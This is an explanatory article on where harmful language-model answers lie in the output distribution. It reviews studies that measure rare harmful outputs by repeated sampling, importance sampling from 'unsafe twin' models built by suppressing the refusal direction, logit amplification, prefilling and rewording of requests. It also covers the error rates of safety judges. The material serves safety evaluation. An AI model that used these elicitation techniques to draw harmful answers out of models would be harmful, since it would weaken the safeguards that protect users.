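# Do harmful model outputs lie in the low-probability tail or the high-probability center?

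## What "tail" and "center" mean for a model's answers

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the software running the model picks one. Together, these probabilities form the model's output distribution for that prompt. Some of the probability goes to harmful answers, such as working instructions for a fraud or an assurance that it is safe to swallow twenty strong painkillers at once. Developers train their models to decline requests for such answers, but this training rarely reduces the probability of a harmful answer to zero. The remaining harmful answers may lie in the tail, among the improbable answers, or near the center, among the probable ones.

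Writers on AI safety mostly place harmful outputs in the tail. According to Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, safety training "often suppresses rather than eliminates unsafe behaviors" and leaves rare failures in the long tail of the output distribution. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use "tail risk" for the probability that a model answers a given prompt harmfully. But in *Output Scouting*, Bell and Fonseca (2024) searched two openly available models for dangerous advice and found that many of the bad answers scored as fairly probable, so they warn against equating rare answers with catastrophic ones. These claims can all be true because "probable" describes different things in them.

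"Tail" can refer to the distribution of a model's inputs or of its outputs, and Angell and colleagues separate the two. A strange prompt that defeats a model's safety training lies in the tail of the inputs. Every prompt, however plain, also has a tail of unlikely outputs, and only this tail is relevant to where harmful answers lie.

### Building an answer token by token

Models handle text in pieces called tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a Meta model that Bell and Fonseca tested, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software picks a token and appends it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the process repeats until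 a special token marks the end.

The model never draws up a list of complete answers with a probability beside each. The steps imply one all the same. The probability of one exact answer, its sequence probability, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here T is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability of that token given the prompt and all the tokens before it. Because of this conditioning, a word that was very unlikely as the start of an answer can make the next word almost certain. The possible answers form a tree in which each fork is a choice of next token and each path from the root is one answer. The first few tokens of a path are the answer's opening, and the rest are its continuation.

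Every factor in the product is at most 1, so long answers get small products simply for being long. Researchers who want to compare answers of different lengths often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead:

length-normalized probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

An answer with a length-normalized probability of 0.8 is as likely as an answer of the same length in which every token has probability 0.8. Bell and Fonseca base their warning on this measure.

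Both measures describe a single answer. The probability of a set of answers is the sum of its members' sequence probabilities, so a thousand different wordings of "no" can together be very likely even if none of them is very likely alone. The set that matters most here contains every answer to the prompt that a judge would call harmful, and its total probability is the harmful mass. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, write it as this sum over answers up to a fixed length. Angell and colleagues define the same quantity as the chance that one answer sampled from the model is harmful.

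The judge is usually another language model. Angell and colleagues use one that comes with StrongREJECT, a collection of 313 harmful requests. It scores each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count an answer as harmful if it scores at least 0.75. Harmful mass therefore depends on the judge and the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 can increase the mass but not reduce it, even if the model stays the same. Harmful mass is the total probability of harmful answers to a single request. It differs from the attack success rate, a common figure in safety testing, which is the share of harmful requests for which at least one tested answer was harmful.

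### How the software picks, and what training changes

The simplest way to pick tokens is to draw each one at random in proportion to its probability. Under this plain sampling, the chance of getting a particular complete answer equals its sequence probability. Most products adjust the procedure. Temperature sharpens or flattens each next-token distribution before the draw. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 to about 0.67 and 0.33. Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the fewest tokens that together reach probability p. Each of these settings produces a new output distribution with its own harmful mass, so a measurement of that mass is hard to interpret without knowing the settings used.

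Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it involves no chance. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of generation methods, describes it as a naive approximation to the mode, the single most probable complete answer. Greedy decoding can miss the mode because it chooses each token without considering what follows. Suppose one first token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, while another first token has probability 0.4 and its best continuation has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first path, whose total probability is 0.30, and misses the second, at 0.36.

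Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For one next-token distribution, it is the sum of −p log p over all tokens. It is zero when a single token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The branching factor is easier to interpret because it expresses entropy as an effective number of next tokens. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) defines it as the exponential of the average per-token entropy. A branching factor of 2 means that the next token is, on average, as uncertain as a fair coin flip.

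A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Developers turn it into an aligned model by training it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. These refusals tend to be formulaic. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model, began 96.1 percent of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

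### Several questions in one

The question of tail or center can mean several things. It can be about whether the first token of a harmful answer ranks low among the possible next tokens, or whether one exact text has a small sequence probability. Someone deciding whether a model is fit to release probably cares more about the harmful mass, since that is the rate at which harm will occur under plain sampling. Someone who asks what the model would "most likely" answer is asking whether the mode is harmful.

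These questions can have different answers for the same model and prompt. Kapoor and colleagues give a small tree of continuations in which greedy decoding ends in a refusal, although the harmful branches together have a probability of 0.28. In the opposite case, a model could spread 0.95 of its probability evenly over a thousand differently worded refusals and put the remaining 0.05 on one stock harmful reply. Each refusal would then have a probability of 0.00095, so the harmful reply would be the most likely single answer, even though 19 samples in 20 would be harmless. What real models do has to be measured, and the four that Kapoor and colleagues tested differ a hundredfold.

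There is also no natural line between tail and center. A one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output is negligible for a single user, but Angell and colleagues point out that a service handling a million such queries a day should expect about one harmful output daily.

### Every long answer is improbable

If "improbable" means "improbable as an exact text", the term is nearly useless for long answers, because all of them are improbable in this sense. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that when a language model generates a long text by sampling, the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities is, with high probability, close to the average entropy of the distributions from which the tokens came. The gap shrinks as the text grows. So the probability of a sampled answer falls roughly exponentially with its length, at a rate set by the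 entropy.

At a branching factor of 2, a typical answer of 300 tokens has a probability near 1 in 10⁹⁰. Yang and colleagues found branching factors as low as 1.2 at the start of aligned models' answers. Even if the branching factor stayed at 1.2 throughout, a typical 300-token answer would have a probability of about 2 in 10²⁴. The exact text of a helpful recipe would be as improbable as that of a harmful answer with the same length and entropy.

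For short texts, probability is less thinly spread but still covers many possible outputs. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 samples per sentence from machine translation models and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations. On text similar to the training data, the total averaged between 16.4 and 57.8 percent, depending on the language pair, so the samples often missed much of the distribution.

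### Why the mode can be an oddity

If every long answer is improbable, the most probable one need not be typical. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. It is about 11 million times likelier than any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are more than 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they have a probability of about 8 percent, while the probability of all heads is less than 1 in 10²².

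*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) informally describes information theory's "typical set" as the samples one would expect when sampling from a distribution. The textbook definition assumes a process whose statistics stay stable over time. Language models violate that assumption, and the result of Mudireddy and colleagues is useful partly because it doesn't require it. For a long answer, then, "center" can mean either the region where samples land or the single most probable answer, and the two can differ.

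*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that even a perfectly trained language model can have a worthless mode, its single most probable output. The paper imagines a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts, all equally likely, and training data in which one of ten bad texts occasionally replaces the right one. Because there are so few bad texts, each can be more probable than any single good abstract even when bad texts are rare overall. A good abstract remains the mode only if the rate of bad examples stays below 7.9 in 10³⁰. At a rate of one in a trillion, the mode is a bad text, but sampling from the model would produce a bad text only about once in a trillion draws.

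Yoshida and colleagues then searched for the exact modes of real models, using 1,000 instructions for each. The most probable answer was an empty text in 70.7 percent of cases for the base model LLaMA-7B, compared with 16 percent for Alpaca and 7.7 percent for Guanaco, two versions trained further on instructions. Empty modes occurred mostly with open-ended requests, where many good answers share the probability. These are small models from 2023, and the drop after instruction training suggests that empty modes are less common in chat models. Even then, whether the mode is harmful is only weak evidence of how much total probability the harmful answers have.

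High probability does not guarantee quality either. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) had people rate stories and summaries that models generated with several decoding methods. The best-rated texts had an information content (the negative logarithm of their probability) close to the model's entropy. Badly rated texts tended to be much more probable than the best-rated ones.

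### One harmful answer, measured four ways

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. A user makes a harmful request, and the model has two possible first tokens. One starts a refusal and has probability 0.999, and the other starts to comply and has probability 0.001. In this example, every answer that starts to comply is harmful, and no other answer is. The two answers to compare are a harmful one with 49 more tokens after the first, each with probability 0.8, and a refusal with 19 more tokens after the first, each with probability 0.9.

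| Measure | Harmful answer (50 tokens) | Refusal (20 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Probability of the exact answer | about 0.00000002 | about 0.13 |
| Length-normalized probability | about 0.70 | about 0.90 |
| Probability of all answers of that kind | about 0.001 | about 0.999 |

The exact harmful text is deep in the tail, with a probability near 2 in 100 million. All harmful answers together are about 50,000 times more likely. If a million users sent this prompt, the model would give about a thousand harmful answers, almost certainly all different, and the chance that this particular text was among them would be under 2 percent. The refusal has a probability of about 0.13 and is also the mode, because any other refusal must differ from it at some token, where the alternative has a probability of 0.1 or less.

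By length-normalized probability, the harmful answer scores 0.70, not far below the refusal's 0.90. Anyone who saw only these two scores would hardly guess that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000. The scores are close because the geometric mean spreads the one rare opening token over all 50 tokens. Without that opening, the harmful answer would score 0.80. If the answer were 500 tokens long, with the same opening and every later token still at 0.8, its score would rise to 0.79, while the probability of the exact text would drop below 1 in 10⁵¹ and the harmful mass would stay at 0.001. The normalized score mainly measures how likely the model is to continue the text at each token once the answer has begun.

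The compliant token is very improbable, but it ranks second because there are only two tokens. A truncation rule that keeps the two most likely tokens would therefore keep it, while a rule that keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95 percent would remove it, along with the harmful probability mass.

### Two accounts of safety training

Researchers disagree about how safety training produces such a distribution. The mass-shift account holds that training moves probability from compliance to refusal, whether or not the overall spread changes. Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with their base models token by token along harmful answers. They found that the next-token distributions differ mainly over the first few tokens, so training has mainly made refusing openings more likely. The lower-entropy account holds that training narrows the distribution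 as a whole. Yang and colleagues report that alignment reduces the branching factor two- to fivefold, and they propose that it steers models onto narrow paths already present in the base model. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, apply this idea to safety. In four aligned models, they measured lower per-token entropy in refusals than in harmful answers, and they then trained models with low entropy as the reward.

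## How much probability harmful answers carry

If a model answers a request harmfully with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful answer in N independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.001, a tester who draws one answer has a 0.1 percent chance of seeing a harmful one, while a tester who draws 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one. Most safety tests draw only one or a few answers per request, so they cannot distinguish a probability of 0.001 from zero. Measuring a probability that small takes either a great many samples or a method that avoids the need for them.

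### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues first gave five aligned models the 313 StrongREJECT requests, worded plainly and with no trick for getting past safety training. For each request, they took one greedy answer and 10,000 samples at temperature 1 from each model. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
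|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to five requests. With 10,000 chances at each, it did so for about 230.

These percentages are attack success rates, which have to be converted to harmful mass. In 10,000 samples, a harmful mass of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10 percent chance of producing at least one harmful answer, a mass of 1 in 10,000 has a 63 percent chance, and a mass of 3 in 10,000 has a 95 percent chance. So the quarter of requests that never drew a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B probably have masses below about 3 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also did a smaller run, with 100 samples for each of 100 requests, and this model gave harmful answers to 11 percent of them. A mass of 3 in 100 would nearly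 always have produced a harmful answer in that run. For most plain requests, then, the harmful mass of Llama-3.1-8B seems to be between 1 in 10,000 and 3 in 100, which is in the tail by most standards but not astronomically small. Olmo-3-7B's harmful mass is mostly lower. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of the five, is an exception, since even its greedy answer was harmful for one request in six.

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when samples were few, but to more beyond about 1,000 samples. Presumably Qwen has more requests for which harmful answers are fairly likely, and also more for which they have almost no probability. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, likewise found that repeated sampling can change the safety rankings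 of models under attack.

Even 10,000 sampled answers to a single request give an imprecise estimate of the probability of a harmful answer. If that probability is 0.001, about ten of the answers will be harmful, and a count of ten gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.0005 to 0.0018. If it is 0.0001, one answer will be harmful on average, which is enough to estimate little more than the order of magnitude.

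### Sampling from an unsafe twin

Importance sampling gets around this by drawing answers from a different model, the proposal, that gives harmful answers often. The tester then discounts each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Let p(x) be the original model's probability for an answer x, let q(x) be the proposal's, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The harmful mass is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing, but it turns the sum into an average over draws from the proposal:

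estimated harmful mass = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to x_k are the k answers drawn from the proposal.

The invented model from earlier starts to comply with probability 0.001, and its answer is then always harmful. Suppose that an unsafe version starts to comply with probability 0.5 and otherwise behaves identically. Each harmful answer from the unsafe version then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 500 of 1,000 draws from it are harmful, so the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is 500 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.001, with a typical error of about 3 percent. Sampling the original model 1,000 times would produce one harmful answer on average, and quite often none.

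The method needs a proposal that can produce every harmful answer the original model can. In theory, the best proposal is the original model restricted to its own harmful answers. Every weight would then equal the harmful mass, so one sample would be enough to measure it, but nobody knows how to sample from this proposal directly. An unsafe variant of the same model is a practical substitute. It shares the original's vocabulary, knowledge and phrasing, so its harmful answers should resemble the original's rare ones. An unrelated unsafe model would work poorly because the weight multiplies the ratio of the two models' probabilities across every token. If those probabilities differ by a steady 5 percent per token, the weight is off by a factor of about two million after 300 tokens.

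Angell and colleagues make the unsafe variant by partly suppressing the refusal direction in the model's activations. To keep it close to the original, they can also blend the two models' next-token probabilities at every step, or have the variant write the first few tokens and the original write the rest. In the second case, the remaining tokens have the same probabilities as under the original, so only the opening affects the weight. They tuned these choices on a tenth of the requests, then drew 1,000 answers per request from the chosen variant and compared the resulting estimates with those from 10,000 plain samples. The estimates mostly agreed, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples are enough when the total probability of harmful answers is around 1 in 10,000.

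The comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answers, since there was nothing to compare with. That is reasonable, but it means the agreement was not tested on the rarest cases, where the method would be most useful.

### Blind spots of the unsafe twin

Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer. It writes a blunt list with probability 0.0001 and a story containing the same information with probability 0.0009. The unsafe variant writes the list half the time and the story once in a million. A run of 1,000 draws from the variant will almost certainly contain lists and no stories, so the estimated probability of a harmful answer will be about 0.0001, a tenth of the true value, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error. The estimator is still correct on average, but only because about one run in a thousand includes a story,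 whose weight of 900 raises that run's estimate to about 0.9, which is far too high.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They also object that Angell and colleagues need harmful examples to build and tune their variant, and finding those examples can itself be a rare-event problem. Their own method trains the proposal by adjusting the original model's weights to make the rare event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They check its estimates on events with reliable reference probabilities, such as the presence of particular tokens, rather than on harm. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, using 128 draws from a trained proposal based on GPT-2 Small, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, so roughly one estimate in twenty was still off by a factor of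 16 or more.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) start from a finished answer, then repeatedly cut it off at some point and regenerate the rest. They keep or reject each new version so that the sequence of answers moves toward the rare outcome. They tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, with hard-to-read text as the rare outcome. Yang, Mittal and colleagues report that the method never produced any of their test events whose verified probability was below about 1 in 100,000.

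Angell and colleagues' method performed poorly in an independent trial on harmful requests. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, used 10,000 plain samples to measure the probability that Llama-3.1-8B answers StrongREJECT requests harmfully. For three of the requests, the probability was 0.0025, 0.026 and 0.038, which fits the range inferred above. They then ran Angell and colleagues' importance sampler with 1,024 samples per run. Averaged over five runs, its estimates missed these reference values by 129, 31 and 44 percent. Plain sampling with the same budget should typically miss by about 28, 9 and 7 percent, so the importance sampler was less accurate.

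The likely reason is that the supposedly unsafe proposal was no more harmful than the original on two of the three requests. By the paper's own figures, it gave harmful answers in 0.4, 2.3 and 1.9 percent of draws. This looks more like poor tuning than a flaw in the principle, but it suggests that the 10- to 20-fold saving is not guaranteed.

Liu and colleagues propose an estimator that doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. It starts many answers in parallel from the original model and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it uses the model's internal activations to sort the unfinished answers into groups, then copies answers in sparse groups and removes some from crowded ones. It reweights the answers so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is unbiased however the groups are chosen. Its errors on the three requests were 26, 14 and 16 percent, which is better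 than the importance sampler but no better than plain sampling should achieve. It should have an advantage with rarer events. In a test where toxic stories occurred at a rate near 1 in 80,000, its better versions needed about half as many samples as plain sampling.

The method can also stay accurate when the definition of harm changes, which matters because the probability assigned to harmful answers depends heavily on the judge's cut-off. In a second story test, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxicity after collecting the samples. The importance sampler's error rose from 3 to 58 percent because its proposal distribution had specialised in the old definition, while most versions of their own estimator stayed within a few percent.

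### What rewording does

Because their estimator takes little compute, Angell and colleagues could test how much phrasing affects the result. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without telling it to make them more effective, and estimated the harmful mass for every one. Paraphrasing often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. For one request, about spreading hostility toward foreigners, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.00000013 with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst of the 25 paraphrases. For Phi-4, it rose from 0.0000009 to 0.19.

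The small estimates in these pairs may be too low. An estimate of 1 in 10 million may mean only that the unsafe variant used for sampling missed the relevant answers. For another request, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which is too small to confirm by plain sampling. But even if the true starting probability for Llama were a thousand times higher than estimated, the worst paraphrase would still have raised it about 2,000-fold.

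Picking the largest of 25 noisy estimates also exaggerates the effect, but Angell and colleagues later sampled answers directly. With 100 plain samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the original requests and 61 percent of the worst paraphrases. The share rose from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4.

Some paraphrases change the request. In one printed example, a customer who wants to trick a shop into a refund becomes a customer who is thinking of disputing a charge and asks how to do so legally. Some of the increase may therefore come from milder requests that a model has less reason to refuse. Still, Angell and colleagues found the paraphrases generally equivalent in meaning, and most of the printed ones ask for the same thing as the original. Whether harmful answers sit in the tail therefore depends on the model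 and the exact wording of the request, not just on the topic.

### Adding up the likely branches

Kapoor and colleagues build a tree of likely openings instead of sampling answers. Starting from the prompt, they keep the tokens the model rates most probable, then repeat this from each of those tokens until the tree is eight tokens deep. A judge model labels the end of each branch as harmful or safe, and the harmful mass is the sum of the harmful branches' probabilities. The calculation involves no randomness, so repeating it on the same model gives the same number.

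Under greedy decoding, four aligned models gave no harmful answers to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. The total probability of harmful answers in the tree of possible outputs was 0.211 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, 0.004 for both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B. If the Mistral figure is right, a user who sampled from that model on these requests would get a harmful answer about one time in five, even though greedy decoding produced none.

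The tree leaves out most of what the model could write. At each step it keeps the fewest tokens that together reach 99 percent probability, up to a maximum of two. When the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.99 or more, the tree keeps only that token and does not count harmful answers that start any other way. A model that refuses 999 times in 1,000, always with the same first token, would score zero even if its one other answer was harmful. The tree method therefore measures harm near the center, along paths that branch only where the most likely token has a probability below 0.99. Kapoor and colleagues count the discarded probability as unknown, so their figures are a lower bound on the probability of harmful answers, as long as the judge classifies the branches correctly.

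That condition is hard to meet because the judge is given only eight tokens. An opening that sounds compliant can still lead to a warning, a vague generality or a late refusal. To check the method, Kapoor and colleagues took 30 of the requests, wrapped each in 18 known jailbreak disguises, drew 100 full answers for each of the 540 combinations, and had a second judge model score them. The rank correlation between the tree's figure and the sampled rate was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model, so the tree ranks prompts by danger fairly well. But the check did not cover the undisguised requests, and a rank correlation cannot show whether 0.211 should have been 0.1 or 0.3.

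### Amplifying the difference between two models

Other methods work on logits, the token scores that go into the softmax. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) compares a model before and after a stage of training. At every token, it adds a multiple of the change in each logit to the later model's logits. Sampling from the result approximates a model whose training had gone further in the same direction, so behavior that training has made slightly more likely becomes much more likely.

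Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tried this on a stage of OLMo 2 1B's training that used reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for answers that pass automatic checks. The test prompt was a mild request for something hurtful to say about a birthday party. Before this stage, the model refused in all 50,000 samples. Afterward, it complied about once in 100. After only 5 percent of the training, the ordinary model still never complied in 50,000 samples, but the amplified model complied once in 25.

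Goodfire sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p truncation at 0.95, so its count of zero in 50,000 applies only to those settings. The model's full distribution may have contained some compliance all along. A count of zero in 50,000 would normally put the probability below about 6 in 100,000, which would mean the training stage raised it at least 160-fold. The judge model also applied the label "harmful" loosely. One of the flagged answers Goodfire prints is "That's so funny you'd forget my big day; we can't count on you." The result still establishes that a training stage can change the probability of harmful answers to a prompt by orders of magnitude without anyone intending it.

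Amplification finds behavior but does not measure how common it is. Goodfire says the amplified rate overstates the real one. In another of its experiments, 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful under ordinary sampling, compared with 1 in 30 after amplification. Without the ordinary samples, Goodfire could not have worked out the first rate from the second.

Mixing logits in the other direction, toward a less safe model, can help estimate how often a safe model produces harmful outputs. A tester can blend the safe model with a less safe variant, measure the harmful rate in blends where harm is common enough to count, and extrapolate to the safe model alone. The less regular the trend, the less reliable the estimate. Like importance sampling, this method tends to miss kinds of harm that the less safe variant rarely produces, because they barely affect the trend.

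*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) mixes logits only to find examples of harmful answers. It combines a model's ordinary next-token distribution with that of the same model under instructions to misbehave. In conversations with Qwen3.5-4B, the full method raised the average judge score for encouraging self-harm from 51 to 100 percent of the maximum. The ordinary model gave the tokens in these answers probabilities about as high as those in answers found by plain sampling, partly because Skapars and Manino selected settings and samples to keep token probabilities high. The results show that harmful answers with ordinary token probabilities exist, but they don't measure the total probability of such answers.

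### When the judge errs more often than the model

Rare harm is where a judge's mistakes matter most. The rate that a tester measures is made up of two parts:

measured rate = (share of harmful answers the judge catches) × p + (false positive rate) × (1 − p)

When the judge misses harmful answers, the estimate shrinks in proportion. Catching half of them halves the estimate, which hardly matters when the values of interest span five orders of magnitude. False positives are worse because they add a constant amount. If the true harmful mass is 1 in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000, then 10,000 samples produce about one correct flag and ten false ones. False positives also distort counts of "at least one harmful answer", because they accumulate by the same formula as real harm. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a perfectly safe model has a 63 percent chance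 of failing a 10,000-sample test.

Actual judges are often far less accurate than that. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight judges on 1,040 answers from two Llama models under an automated attack. People had labelled 48 of the answers as harmful. Among the other 992, the classifier from the HarmBench test suite wrongly flagged 6, Llama Guard 3 flagged 20, a keyword matcher 27 and OpenAI's moderation model 45. These four judges therefore had false positive rates of 0.6 to 4.5 percent, and the lowest rate is 60 times a harmful probability mass of 1 in 10,000.

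Keyword matching can fail completely under repeated sampling. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model gave 100 answers to each of 50 plain requests, and a judge that checked for refusal phrases marked at least one answer to every request as a "success". Some of the marked answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

Errors at such rates cannot explain the results of Angell and colleagues. If their judge had flagged 0.6 percent of all harmless answers, each request would have collected about 60 false flags in 10,000 samples, and every model would have scored 100 percent. Instead, the judge flagged none of Olmo-3-7B's roughly 2.6 million answers to about 257 requests. It evidently flags almost no ordinary refusals. Its mistakes must be concentrated in answers that neither refuse nor help, such as hedged overviews or rambling text that sounds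 compliant. These answers are also rare, so they are easy to mistake for rare harmful ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines answers that the same StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. People labelled 6,642 of them, from four models and five ways of asking, including plain requests. The paper reports 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless but swaps their percentages. The counts fit its statement that labels become fewer from the harmless end of the scale to the harmful one, so probably only about 22 percent of the flags were correct. That figure can't simply be applied to Angell and colleagues' samples, because most of the methods were attacks, some with up to 10,000 attempts per request, and attacks produce stranger text than plain requests do. If it did apply, the probability of a harmful answer to a typical request would fall by a factor of about five, for example from 0.001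 to 0.0002. Such an answer would still be in the tail and would still turn up in a large service. The correction would matter more for requests that count as harmful because of only one or two flags in 10,000.

The studies handle judge error differently. Angell and colleagues name it as a limitation. The agreement between their importance sampler and plain sampling does not rule it out, because the same judge scored both. Liu and colleagues likewise define harm by the StrongREJECT score. Kapoor and colleagues add a second judge model, which guards against the quirks of one judge but not against mistakes that both make, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found cases where several judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Yang, Mittal and colleagues avoid judge error by estimating the probabilities of events for which these are independently established, but they do not study harm.

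*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first, and multiplying the measured rate by the share of flags that people confirm. Checking the flags takes little work when harm is rare, since a person has to read only three answers if a request yields three flags in 10,000 samples.

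## Unlikely openings followed by likely continuations

The harmful mass of a prompt does not reveal which part of a harmful answer is improbable. Splitting every answer into an opening and a continuation turns the mass into a sum over all possible openings:

harmful mass = Σ P(opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Two models could each give harmful answers with a probability of 0.001. The first writes a compliant opening once in 1,000 answers and always follows it with harm, as in the invented example earlier. The second writes a neutral opening in half its answers and follows it with harm once in 500 times. If each model always began with its opening, the first would be harmful every time, while the second's rate of harm would only double.

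### A search that aimed at improbable answers

Bell and Fonseca based their warning about rare and catastrophic answers on a search method they call Output Scouting. They wrote six yes-or-no questions to which "yes" is bad advice, such as whether one can ignore a court summons, put chemical waste in the regular trash or fire an employee for being pregnant. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from each of two models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, by ordinary sampling, and another 1,000 from each by scouting.

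Scouting samples each answer at an auxiliary temperature, which can go as high as 10, and records each chosen token's probability at the model's normal setting. It uses these probabilities to compute the answer's score, which is its length-normalized probability. After a few answers, it fits a curve that predicts the score from the auxiliary temperature. It then uses the curve to choose the temperature for each new answer, so that the scores of all 1,000 answers approximate a distribution fixed in advance. For their main results, Bell and Fonseca chose a distribution heavily concentrated near zero, with a mean of about 0.09.

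Across the 12 combinations of question and model, scouting found 383 harmful answers and ordinary sampling found 32. The highest scores among the scouted answers were close to 0.6. Bell and Fonseca attribute such scores to answers that start with a few unlikely tokens, such as "Yes, it's okay", and continue with many likely ones.

The averages in their results are easy to misread. In five of the 12 combinations, both methods found harmful answers:

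| Question and model | Scouting: harmful answers (average score) | Ordinary sampling: harmful answers (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| Court summons, Llama | 28 (0.06) | 6 (0.50) |
| Weak password, Llama | 20 (0.06) | 3 (0.57) |
| Chemical waste, Llama | 31 (0.05) | 1 (0.54) |
| Painkiller overdose, Llama | 30 (0.07) | 17 (0.50) |
| Painkiller overdose, Mistral | 64 (0.13) | 5 (0.77) |

The search aimed at a mean of 0.09, so harmless answers from the same search would also have scored low. The scouted averages, which run from 0.02 to 0.13 across all 12 combinations, therefore don't show that harmful answers lie in the low-probability tail. The right-hand column describes the harmful answers that users of these models would meet, and their average scores are about 0.5 or higher.

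The low-scoring scouted answers must contain unlikely tokens throughout, as one would expect from text sampled at a high temperature, rather than a rare opening followed by a likely continuation. One rare token cannot pull the score of a 30-token answer down to 0.06. If the other 29 tokens each had a probability of 0.6, the first would need a probability near 1 in 10³⁰. A score of 0.50 fits the pattern of a rare opening much better, since one token at 0.001 followed by 29 tokens at about 0.62 would produce it. However, 30 tokens at 0.5 each would produce the same score, so a single score per answer cannot distinguish the two cases.

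The experiment has other limits. The yes-or-no format puts the harm in the first word by design. Answers stopped at 30 tokens, so some may have gone on to add a caveat. The base temperature was 0.5, and most of the same answers would score lower at a temperature of 1. Of the 32 ordinary harmful answers, 22 concern the painkiller question. Bell and Fonseca suspect that the models got its hidden arithmetic (twenty pills of 500 mg) wrong. If so, those answers are factual mistakes, which safety training against harmful requests does little to address.

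### Writing the first words for the model

Researchers can test this more directly by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the answer and letting the model continue. Qi and colleagues prefilled the openings of both refusals and harmful answers, using the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI test set.

They first gave refusal openings to base models. Without one, Llama-2-7B answered 68.6 percent of the instructions harmfully. When its answer had to start with one of five short refusals, the rate fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the wording. For Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4 percent to between 1.0 and 14.1 percent. "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate most for both models. Pretraining alone evidently teaches a model that harmful answers seldom follow such a phrase, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making the phrase likely.

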